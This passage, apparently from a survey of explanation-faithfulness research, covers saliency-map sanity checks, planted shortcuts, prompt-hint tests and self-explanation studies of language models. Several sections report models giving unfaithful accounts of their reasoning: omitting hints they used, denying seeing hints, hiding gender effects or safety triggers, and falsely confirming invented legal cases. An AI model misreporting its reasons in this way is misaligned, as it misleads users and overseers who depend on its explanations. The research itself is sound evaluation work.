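In the middle group, the maps still showed a recognisable bird after several blocks of the network had been randomised, although the signed correlation had collapsed almost as soon as the top layers changed. Both methods in this group multiply something by the input, and an image multiplied by random numbers still looks like the image, especially if its background is zero, as in MNIST. The shuffled-label test gave similar results. Gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially, while Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit for a network that had only memorised random labels.

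### A saliency map made without a model

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness in an image. It uses no training data or classifier, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. The closest matches were the maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, the methods that randomisation affected least.

They explained the resemblance with a very small network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter and on which nearby results were positive. In a uniform region, the pattern of positive results is the same everywhere, and so is the gradient. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map whatever the filter has learned. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird may mistake it for evidence that the network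 recognises birds.

The edge detector is a control explanation, made without access to the model. A saliency map can count as evidence about the network only if it contains something the edge detector's output lacks.

### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept that an explanation should depend on the model but argue that the sanity-check results depended on the choice of task. Because an MNIST image contains only a digit, the saliency map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and the map for an untrained network may highlight it too. The two maps would then match even if the method were perfectly sensitive to the model.

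Yona and Greenfeld built tasks where the right map would differ from an untrained network's. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. In another, they paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks and gave clearly different maps for the random ones. The plain gradient did the same, so the revised test gave no reason to prefer either method. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check may be so easy to pass that it can't distinguish between methods.

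Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the randomisation test to rank methods. They compared it with a test that blurs parts of the image and measures the effect on the output. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients on the blurring test, but it ranks below all three on the randomisation test.

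Part of their explanation is that the test rewards noise. SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C₂ is a constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero, which leaves only C₂ in the numerator. A "method" that returned fresh random noise every time would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which helps them pass.

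Randomising from the top also leaves much of the model in place. A network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers and g is the upper ones. If φ ignores a pixel, the whole network ignores it, whatever the weights in g. A faithful map should give that pixel a score near zero both before and after g is randomised, so some similarity between the two maps is correct. When Binder and colleagues randomised the upper layers of one network, the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant and the outline of a fish kept its high scores. In networks with skip connections, which copy signals past a layer, randomising one layer may barely change even the output.

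Failing the test is therefore weaker evidence than it first appeared. Chaszczewicz (2023) points out in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that a failure does not prove that a method is insensitive to weights in general, because the network's architecture alone may produce a sensible-looking map for that particular task.

Passing proves even less, because it shows only that something about the model affects the explanation. Suppose a method returns the toy model's weights in reverse order, giving cholesterol 0.6 and age 0.1. Its scores change whenever the weights change, so it passes, but it identifies the wrong cause for the diagnosis.

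### Why self-explanations need a different test

An attribution method is a separate program from the network it explains, so it still runs when the network's weights are randomized. A language model writes its own explanation, so with random weights it would produce meaningless strings instead of an answer and reasons. Every self-explanation would therefore pass a test that checks only whether the explanation changes when the weights are randomized, including one that the model had copied from a textbook.

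A usable test has to change the decision or the explainer without damaging the ability to write. An evaluator can fine-tune the model to follow a new decision rule, ask it to explain an answer it did not choose, or have another model write the explanation.

### Changing the decision rule

Suppose a language model diagnoses heart disease mainly from age, and says so. An evaluator fine-tunes it on examples in which only cholesterol matters, checks that its diagnoses now follow cholesterol, and asks for an explanation again. If the model still cites age, its explanation did not depend on the rule. The training examples must contain decisions only, because a model that has read a description of the new rule could just repeat it. (Researchers also edit what models know in order to grade the faithfulness tests themselves.)

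Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ran a numerical version of this test on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth choosing a condo. The options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. The models trained on 50 choices per character and never saw the weights. They could not guess the weights from common sense, since Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

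The researchers then estimated the weights the models had learned by fitting a logistic regression to 50 new choices per character. These matched the intended weights closely, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, with no past choices to look back at, the models reported how heavily they weighted each attribute. The results, as correlations with the learned weights:

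| Who reported the weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model fine-tuned on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after practice at reporting other characters' weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models are the control because they have the same general knowledge but not the new preferences. Their reports were almost useless, so the fine-tuned models' reports did depend on the change. The fine-tuned models' reports were still rough, since a correlation of 0.54 means the reported weights account for about 29% of the variation in the learned ones. Practice at reporting also helped with preferences the researchers had not trained in, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

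Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models' reports come from introspection. Training a model to prefer low ceilings may, as a side effect, train it to describe itself as preferring them. The report would then be accurate without being based on the process that produces the model's choices, and it might become inaccurate if those choices later changed.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) ran nearly this test in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to say whether its answer would change, and to what, if a certain part of the prompt were missing, such as a hint about the right option in a multiple-choice question. The target answers came from the original model's behaviour, but training changed that behaviour somewhat, so some of the targets became wrong for the new model. A model that had only memorised the targets would keep describing the old behaviour.

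The explanations mostly followed the model's new behaviour rather than its old behaviour. Where the two called for different replies, the model's reply matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63% for refusals of requests. The researchers ruled out the possibility that the new behaviour was easier to predict. But the result depended on a penalty that kept the model's behaviour close to the original during training. Without this penalty, the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one. In another experiment, the model could still explain itself when about 70% of the training replies agreed with its current behaviour, but not when 60% or fewer did.

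They also taught the model answers to nonsense questions, but no explanations of those answers. The model correctly predicted the effect of removing the hint 90.5% of the time. As a control, a second model with the same explanation training but without the nonsense questions predicted the first model's behaviour only at chance.

These explanations are narrow. They are closer to predicting the effect of one edit than to giving an open-ended account of reasons, and Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single kind of task. The experiments show that training can tie a model's statements about itself to what it does, but they don't show that the same connection holds when a model without this training is simply asked why it gave an answer.

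### Asking for reasons for an answer the model didn't give

Another test takes less compute because it requires no training. For example, after the model diagnoses a patient with heart disease, the evaluator edits the transcript so that the model appears to have found no heart disease, then asks it to explain that answer. The model might disown the answer, or it might defend it by citing the patient's normal blood pressure. If it defends substituted answers as fluently as its own, its explanations may depend on the answer in the transcript rather than on how it reached its own answer.

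Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, gives a reason to expect this. Like Herrewijnen and colleagues, Sarkar sees an explanation as just another prediction, which cannot reflect how the model produced its answer if the model cannot access that information, such as the activations involved. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they describe. One example is the New York lawyers who cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were and appeared in legal databases.

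This is an argument and an anecdote, not an experiment, and the argument depends on its "if" condition being true. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, the internal states from reading the question are still available when the model writes its explanation, and editing the answer doesn't change them. Guo and colleagues found that their trained model used such states. When they copied activations from one prompt into another, the model's answer and explanation tended to shift in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. So a model can still have information about how it read the question when it explains its answer, but it may not use that information without training.

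The substitution test should use questions that the model answers the same way nearly every time. If a model chooses each of two answers half the time, it could easily have given the substituted answer itself, so defending it proves little. Chat models also tend to go along with what a conversation presents as settled, so a defence may reflect agreeableness.

A model that defends any answer it is given might still explain its genuine answers faithfully. For a more precise test, the evaluator can collect the model's explanations of genuine and substituted answers to the same questions, then have observers use each set to predict the model's decisions on counterfactual inputs. If the model draws on its own decision process, the explanations of genuine answers should lead to better predictions. But they also have an advantage because they argue for the answer the model favours, so the evaluator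 should tell observers the genuine answer in both conditions.

### Explanations by other models

The closest equivalent of the edge detector is a different language model that explains the same input and answer. It can match the first model's writing and its information about heart disease, but it has no access to the first model's workings. If its explanations help observers just as much, the self-explanations have added nothing that required the first model to explain its own answer.

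Mayne, Kang and colleagues included this control in their study of Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), the share of an observer's errors that an explanation removes. They replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the original question. Matching the answers matters because observers would otherwise learn less from the substitute simply because it defended a different decision. To avoid favouritism, they also left out observers from the same family as either model. They used the best three models in each family, with these results:

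| Family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The small mismatches in the last column are due to rounding. In every family, self-explanations helped observers more than other models' explanations did, and the confidence intervals all excluded zero. But the other models' explanations produced between 88% and 95% of the gain, so any capable model could have written most of what helped the observers.

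In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave the company. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed the employee's short time there, while Claude's cited a mix of low salary, junior position, age and education. The researchers then changed the employee's education and time at the company, and the models' predictions differed. All five observers predicted the new answer correctly from the model's own explanation and wrongly from the other model's explanation.

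The advantage was largest on the breast cancer data, at 4.6 points, and smallest on the dilemmas for self-driving cars, at 0.9. A model's ability to reread its own reasoning may explain some of the advantage but can't explain all of it, since the Gemma models don't reason before answering and still had a small advantage. In a direct swap between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.9 points and did not grow steadily with the amount of reasoning.

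### What the difference from a control means

Suppose an observer predicts 700 of 1,000 counterfactual decisions correctly without an explanation, 760 with the model's own explanations, and 751 with a control model's explanations. Dividing each gain by the original 300 errors gives a score of 60/300 = 0.20 for the self-explanations and 51/300 = 0.17 for the control. The self-explanations therefore add 0.03, or nine correct predictions, beyond the control's gain.

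More than 0.03 of the 0.20 may be faithful, because two models may follow the same rule. If both diagnose heart disease from age alone, a perfectly faithful explanation of one also fits the other. Swapping the explanations then makes no difference to the observer, and the score is zero. So when the explanations are similar, the swap can't show whether a self-explanation depends on the model. Yona and Greenfeld's objection to MNIST is similar, since a correct map and an uninformed one look alike when there is only one sensible thing to highlight.

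The difference can also exaggerate what a model knows about itself. In the NSG study, the substitute model explained its own decision and had not studied the original model's decisions. It might have described its own rule perfectly and still misled the observer about the original model's rule. An outsider who had studied hundreds of the original model's decisions might have eliminated the difference.

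Evaluators can reduce the first problem by separately analyzing the counterfactuals on which the two models disagree. Suppose the models agree on 800 of the 1,000 counterfactuals and disagree on 200. Each set of explanations might add 46 correct predictions among the 800, while among the 200 the self-explanations add 14 and the control's explanations add 5. The self-explanations' lead of nine correct predictions then comes entirely from cases where the models' rules give different answers. If the models almost never disagree, the control has little power to detect whether the explanations depend on the model, and a different control model would be better.

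### Do models have privileged access to themselves?

Privileged access means that a model can report something about itself that an outsider could not work out from the same evidence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can recognise in themselves without watching their own behaviour. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, the hypothesis that language models have such access could justify using them to interpret themselves.

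The best-known evidence in favour comes from Felix Binder and colleagues (a different Binder criticised the randomisation test). In *Looking Inward* (2025), they fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on the first one's behaviour to make the same predictions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the first model was more accurate. This control is much stronger than the one in the NSG study, because the second model could learn how the first one tends to behave. Guo and colleagues think their own result may be even stronger evidence, because their model described changes in its behaviour that no training example had described.

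However, predicting an answer is easier than explaining one. Plunkett and colleagues note that a model could predict its own output by computing its answer and then reporting some feature of it, such as the first letter. This would give it an advantage over any outsider, even if it had no information about why it gives that answer.

Several studies have found that models have no advantage in reporting on themselves. In one, Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared their judgements with the probabilities they assigned to the sentences. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'. In another, researchers asked models to report their sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. *In-Context Neurofeedback* reports that a model asked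 for a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting, and that a different model that read the same sentence could estimate the temperature just as well.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments that had seemed to show models reading their own internal states. In one, researchers sorted sentences into two groups by a model's activations and asked the model to predict the group for new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that matched or outperformed the model using only the input words, before the model had processed them. When they instead grouped sentences by an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common group.

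Another experiment added a concept directly to a model's activations and tested whether the model noticed an injected "thought". Singh and colleagues reproduced the effect in some open models, then added trials that left the activations unchanged and used the prompt to tell the model it was obsessed with some topic. The models often reported these as injections too. Even when they could name the prompt as the cause, they could not reliably tell the two apart. A model could therefore produce the original result just by noticing that something is odd. Singh and colleagues add that privileged access would not by itself prove introspection, since a model uses its internal states for everything it does, including judging the sentiment of a review. An evaluator can set aside whether the model is introspecting, because that question concerns how it arrives at an accurate report, not whether the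 report is accurate.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Most of the positive results concern a model's decisions, and the clearest come from models that researchers had fine-tuned. Many of the negative results concern settings and internal quantities that a model gains little by tracking. For ordinary models explaining ordinary decisions, the most direct evidence here is the NSG study's advantage of 2 to 4 points, which might disappear in a comparison with an outside explainer trained on the same decisions. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) does not settle this question for its own experiments, but it proposes the same kind of control, in which a different explainer is trained to predict the first model's responses.

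Training that outsider takes many recorded decisions and a separate round of fine-tuning for every model under test. This is necessary for testing whether a model has special knowledge of itself, but the untrained control is enough for testing whether its explanations are more useful than a second model's.

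## Planting a known cause and looking for it in the explanation

Swapping explanations between models can show that an explanation depends on the model, but not that it names the right causes. Researchers rarely know the right causes, but they can plant one by training or prompting a model so that a particular feature decides its answer. A faithful explanation of that answer should mention the feature, and researchers can check whether it does without knowing how the rest of the model works.

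### Shortcuts planted during training

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted one in the training data of a network that distinguished birds from dogs, by putting every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. The trained network sorted pictures of only sky or only bamboo with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use the background.

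They used SSIM, a similarity measure on which identical maps score 1, to compare the saliency maps from 15 attribution methods with two versions of the correct map. The first version gave all the credit to the background and none to the animal. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on it, and two scored below 0.08. The second version weighted the background by the method's own map of an empty background, and every method scored at least 0.78. VarGrad scored 0.075 on the first version and 0.98 on the second. We know from the planted shortcut which region matters, but not how the scores should be spread over its pixels.

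The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers and rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a model for sale. With gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for a shortcut model that used the background. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both models. Most participants noticed that the shortcut model's maps highlighted something unexpected, but some recommended the model anyway.

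*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) planted shortcuts in text classifiers by adding made-up words to film reviews and online comments. In the first and simplest case, one word determined the label. In the second, the word affected the label only if another made-up word was also present. In the third, the label depended on the order of two words.

They then checked that the model trained with the shortcut was right nearly 100% of the time on texts where only the shortcut predicted the label, which shows that it used the shortcut. They also checked that a model trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, which shows that no other words predicted the label.

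The table gives each method's precision on long film reviews, meaning the share of its top-ranked words that belonged to the shortcut. It covers an LSTM (an older type of network that reads text in order) and BERT (an early transformer).

| Method | LSTM, one word | LSTM, word in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one word | BERT, word in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
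| Gradient (size only) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder word as baseline | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

All four methods found the single-word shortcut in the LSTM, but none reliably found both words of a two-word shortcut. The plain gradient was the best method on BERT and among the worst on the LSTM. Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking their overall size cut its precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46. A method that finds a simple shortcut in one model may therefore fail on another model or shortcut.

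### Shortcuts the user does not suspect

In both studies, the researchers knew where to look, but an engineer who inherits a model usually doesn't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore tested whether explanations could reveal a shortcut to someone who had no reason to suspect it. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into the associated class. For a normal model, that share had to stay below 10%.

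When the image contained the tag and the model relied on it, the maps for the hand X-rays were fairly similar to the ideal map, with SSIM scores from 0.65 for the gradient to 0.81 for Guided Backpropagation. But an engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one. On those, Guided Backpropagation gave similar maps for the shortcut model and the normal model (0.75). The other methods' maps differed more between the two models (0.35 to 0.39), but they couldn't highlight a tag that wasn't in the picture, and the engineer would have no normal model to compare with.

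The methods also gave false alarms. For normal models, which ignored the tag, the maps of tagged images still had a similarity of 0.41 to 0.81 to a map that attributed the prediction entirely to the tag. The blurred background was hard to detect with any of the methods, even when the researchers knew about it.

They then gave 200 people explanations of dog-breed classifiers and told only one group about possible shortcuts. The median ratings for models that relied on a shortcut, on the same scale from 1 to 5, were:

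| Explanation | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| None (predictions only) | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad, an averaged gradient map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV, which scores concepts the user names | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people a little more cautious, but only those who knew about the shortcut and could test for it by name rejected the model. *Explainer Divergence Scores* (2022) also compares explanations of models with and without a shortcut, but it disputes the general conclusion and argues that some methods may be effective even when the user doesn't know what the shortcut is.

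Prose explanations may have an advantage over saliency maps here. A saliency map can only highlight a tag, so the user has to work out what it means. A language model could write that it relied on the tag, and even a user who had never thought of tags would understand. Experiments are needed to test whether models do this.

### Hints in the prompt

With a language model, an evaluator can plant a cause without any training, by adding it to the prompt. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023, and Yanda Chen and colleagues applied it to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). It has four steps:

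1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its explanation mentions the hint.

Suppose a model diagnoses a patient with heart disease. The evaluator adds "A senior cardiologist thinks this patient is healthy", and the model changes its diagnosis. If the model's explanation cites the patient's normal blood pressure and leaves out the cardiologist, the evaluator counts it as unfaithful. Other hints are less direct. The evaluator might arrange the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct answer is always the same letter, put a mark next to one option, or include the answer in what looks like the file's metadata.

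*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that in the early experiments, such cues significantly shifted models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. Some later reasoning models even denied seeing a hint they had used, writing "I don't see any hints in this question." Reasoning models may still be more faithful than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study that found QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 substantially more faithful than non-reasoning models, though it tested only hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user.

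Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test on two small models from the Llama 3 family and one from Gemma 3. They used three sets of reasoning questions and three hints: a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in the metadata, and black squares next to the right option. In every combination, at least 80% of the explanations left out the hint that had changed the answer, and nearly all did when the hint was the metadata or the black squares. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama and the reasoning model Qwen 3 32B, the omission rate generally stayed high, though it fell as low as 65% on one set of questions.

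A language model judged whether each explanation mentioned the hint. Measured against the researchers' own labels, it found only 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. The missed and false mentions partly cancel in the total, so the judge would report about 86% as many mentions as there were (0.31/0.36). The overall rates may therefore be roughly right even though many individual verdicts are wrong.

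### Inserting a word

Hints test for one kind of influence, a suggestion about the answer. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, inserted ordinary words into the question to find any that changed the model's answer. The explanation for the new answer should mention the inserted word that changed it.

In one example, the model had to judge whether a sentence about a man in a black suit supports the statement "A tall person in a suit". It answered that the sentence neither supports nor contradicts the statement. When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", the model correctly answered that the sentences contradict each other, but its explanation, "A man is not a tall person," did not mention "blue", the only word they had added.

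They found such words by trying random adjectives and adverbs and by training a second model to suggest insertions. The models under test were versions of T5, a small language model from before the chatbot era, trained to imitate human explanations. In the highest-scoring setup for each of three datasets, the two search methods together found an insertion that changed the answer but went unmentioned in the explanation for between 37% and 59% of all test questions. The researchers read 800 explanations and found none that mentioned the inserted word by paraphrase.

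The rate depends on how hard the evaluator searches, because a better search finds more words that change the answer. Atanasova and colleagues therefore warn against reading it as an overall rate of unfaithfulness. They also note that an insertion might work indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to other words, and an explanation that cites those words instead could then be correct. They presume this is rare but did not test it.

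### Correlating influence with mention

An explanation can pass the word-insertion test without showing a reader which words mattered. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that a model could repeat the whole question as its explanation. The explanation would then include every inserted word, including those that changed the answer, so the test would find no unfaithful explanations.

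Their remedy is to count the insertions that had no effect as well. A faithful explanation should mention influential words more often than irrelevant ones, so they measure the correlation between influence and mention. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 insertions, with these results:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the decision | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Did not change the decision | 40 | 40 | 80 |
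| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The original test uses only the first row and gives 15 out of 20, or 75%, which looks good. But the explanations also mention half of the words that made no difference. The correlation is

(15 × 40 − 5 × 40) / √(20 × 80 × 55 × 45) = 400 / 1,990 ≈ 0.20

A correlation of 1 would mean that the explanations mentioned exactly the words that changed the decision. A correlation of 0 would mean that whether a word was mentioned had no linear relationship to whether it changed the decision. Explanations that repeat the whole question score 100% on the first test, but their correlation is undefined because every word is mentioned.

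The 2024 version of the test, called the correlational counterfactual test, uses the model's probabilities instead of a yes/no change. Influence is the total variation distance,

½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of answer x before and after the insertion. An insertion that raises an answer from 1% to 49% then counts for much more than one that raises it from 49% to 51%, even though only the second changes which of two answers comes out on top.

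The correction reversed the ranking of two tasks for Llama 2 70B. On a set of common-sense questions, its explanations left out 24.1% of the words that had changed its answer, compared with 29.3% on a task about whether one sentence implies another, so the common-sense explanations looked better. But their correlation was only 0.083, compared with 0.411 for the other task. They left out fewer of those words because they were long and repeated much of the question.

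Siegel, Heess and colleagues later found, in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), that the simpler yes/no version used in the example above explained 92% of the variance in the original correlation. It needs no probabilities, so evaluators can use it on proprietary models. In Cheah and colleagues' 2026 experiments, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B scored close to zero on it before the researchers trained them with a reward based on the same idea.

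The correlation also has a weakness, because it depends on how many insertions change the decision. In the example, 20% of insertions change the decision, and the explanations mention 75% of influential words and 50% of the others. With the same mention rates, the correlation would be 0.07 if only 2% of insertions changed the decision and 0.26 if half did. Random words seldom change a capable model's answer. On one of the 2025 study's datasets, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of Qwen 2.5 72B.

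When influential words are rare, the correlation is also biased towards short explanations. Suppose the same model writes more briefly and now mentions 8 of the 20 influential words and 12 of the 80 others. The gap between the two rates is still 25 percentage points (40% minus 15%), but the correlation rises from 0.20 to 0.25. It rises even though the explanations now leave out most of the influential words.

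The 2025 paper's solution is to prompt the model for explanations at several lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive, and plot how often each length mentions influential words against how often it mentions the rest. The score, F-AUROC, is the area under the resulting curve. It is 0.5 if mentions carry no information about which words are influential and 1 if they separate influential words from the rest perfectly. In the example, the long and short explanations would each score 0.625 alone and 0.67 together, because having both shows that the model can choose which words to drop. The number of influential insertions no longer affects the score, except that the score is noisier when there are few.

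Across 75 models from 13 families, larger models within a family generally scored higher. Siegel and colleagues are cautious about this trend because their tasks involve everyday common sense, where the real reason for an answer is usually respectable. A model might be less likely to state reasons that people would disapprove of. All of these tests also look for the word itself, so they can miss a synonym or credit an explanation that mentions the word in an illogical argument.

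### Testing the causes already in the question

Planting a word tests whether the explanation mentions it, but not whether the explanation is right about the rest of the question, such as a job applicant's age or a patient's symptoms. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) test whether explanations are right about such details.

In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 had to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the applicants' genders and left everything else the same, it chose the older applicant, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

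To find such cases automatically, a second language model (GPT-4o) lists the concepts in a question, such as the applicants' genders, ages and skills, then rewrites the question several times, each time changing or removing one concept. The model under test answers each version 50 times. A concept's causal effect is how much the answer probabilities shift when that concept is changed or removed, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Its implied effect is how often the explanations present the concept as a reason for the answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two effects across a question's concepts. Since most questions contain only a few concepts, a statistical model pools information from similar concepts and questions.

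Matton and colleagues used 30 questions designed to bring out social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams:

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The oldest model scored highest on both, which reverses the trend with model size seen in word insertion. But the uncertainty is large. On the social bias questions, the 90% intervals ran from 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o, so the ranking may not hold up with more questions.

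The pattern behind the scores is more useful than the scores themselves. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping at a bake sale, and the low-income man asks for help with the measurements. The models had to say which man is generally incompetent. All three nearly always answered that they couldn't tell, and the GPT models explained that the actions were ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help, although the actions were just as ambiguous. Mentioning wealth had apparently triggered a safety behavior that the explanations left out.

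GPT-4o left out this kind of influence more often, while GPT-3.5 more often left out actual bias. GPT-3.5 therefore scored better even though its omissions were arguably more harmful, which the score alone doesn't show.

In a medical question about a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but none of Claude's explanations mentioned it. Nearly all of them mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

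This method comes closer to finding a cause that nobody suspects, because the evaluator doesn't have to think of wealth or gender in advance. But it can find only the concepts GPT-4o lists, and only one at a time. If two concepts are correlated, such as a symptom and the test result that confirms it, removing one may change little because the other conveys the same information. The method would then underestimate how much each one matters.

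### Brevity or unfaithfulness

No explanation can include everything that influenced an answer. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test therefore fails to distinguish incomplete explanations from unfaithful ones, and that leaving out a hint does not prove that the rest of the reasoning is false. They offer two main kinds of evidence.

First, they checked whether answers depended on the explanations that had failed the hint test. Replacing the model's written reasoning with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, up to 60% for Llama 3.2 3B with the black squares, and up to 72% for the larger models. In a separate analysis, reasoning written after a hint raised the probability of the hinted answer even when the researchers removed the hint from the prompt.

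This is evidence of causal faithfulness, but the hint test concerns explanatory faithfulness. Suppose the cardiologist's opinion leads the model to write three paragraphs about normal blood pressure, and those paragraphs lead it to answer "healthy". The answer depends on the text, but a reader wouldn't learn from the text that the cardiologist's opinion influenced the answer.

Second, Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of several would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this chance reached almost 90% for Gemma 3 4B with 16 responses, while the two small Llama models stayed below 50%. When the hint was the metadata or the black squares, more responses made little difference for any of the three models. They conclude that the models could often report the professor's influence and had just left it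 out of a particular response.

The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds. If each response independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. A user normally reads one explanation, which in this example would omit the hint 87% of the time. The contrast between the hints is stronger evidence, because it suggests that models can report some influences and almost never report others. Brevity alone doesn't explain why a model would mention a professor but not a line of metadata.

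Given this objection, a missing hint shows only that the model did not report the influence. Showing that the reasoning it gave was false takes other evidence. Asking for explanations at several lengths, as Siegel and colleagues did, helps to show whether the hint was left out for brevity. If a model omits the hint when asked for one sentence but includes it when asked for a full account, brevity was probably the reason. If the full account includes irrelevant details and still omits the hint, brevity is a poor explanation.

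### When models stop following hints

The hint test can measure explanations only when the hint changes the answer. Misleading hints change fewer answers as models improve, so tests that rely on these mistakes have fewer cases to measure, which Mayne, Kang and colleagues call the vanishing signal problem. They quote Anthropic's 2025 model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company reported having no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

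Suppose an evaluator asks two models 1,000 questions with hints. The older model switches to the hinted answer 400 times and mentions the hint in 160 of those cases. The newer one switches only 10 times and mentions the hint in 4. Both mention it in 40% of their switches, but the 95% confidence interval is about 35% to 45% for the older model and about 12% to 74% for the newer one, so the evaluator can't tell whether explanations have improved.

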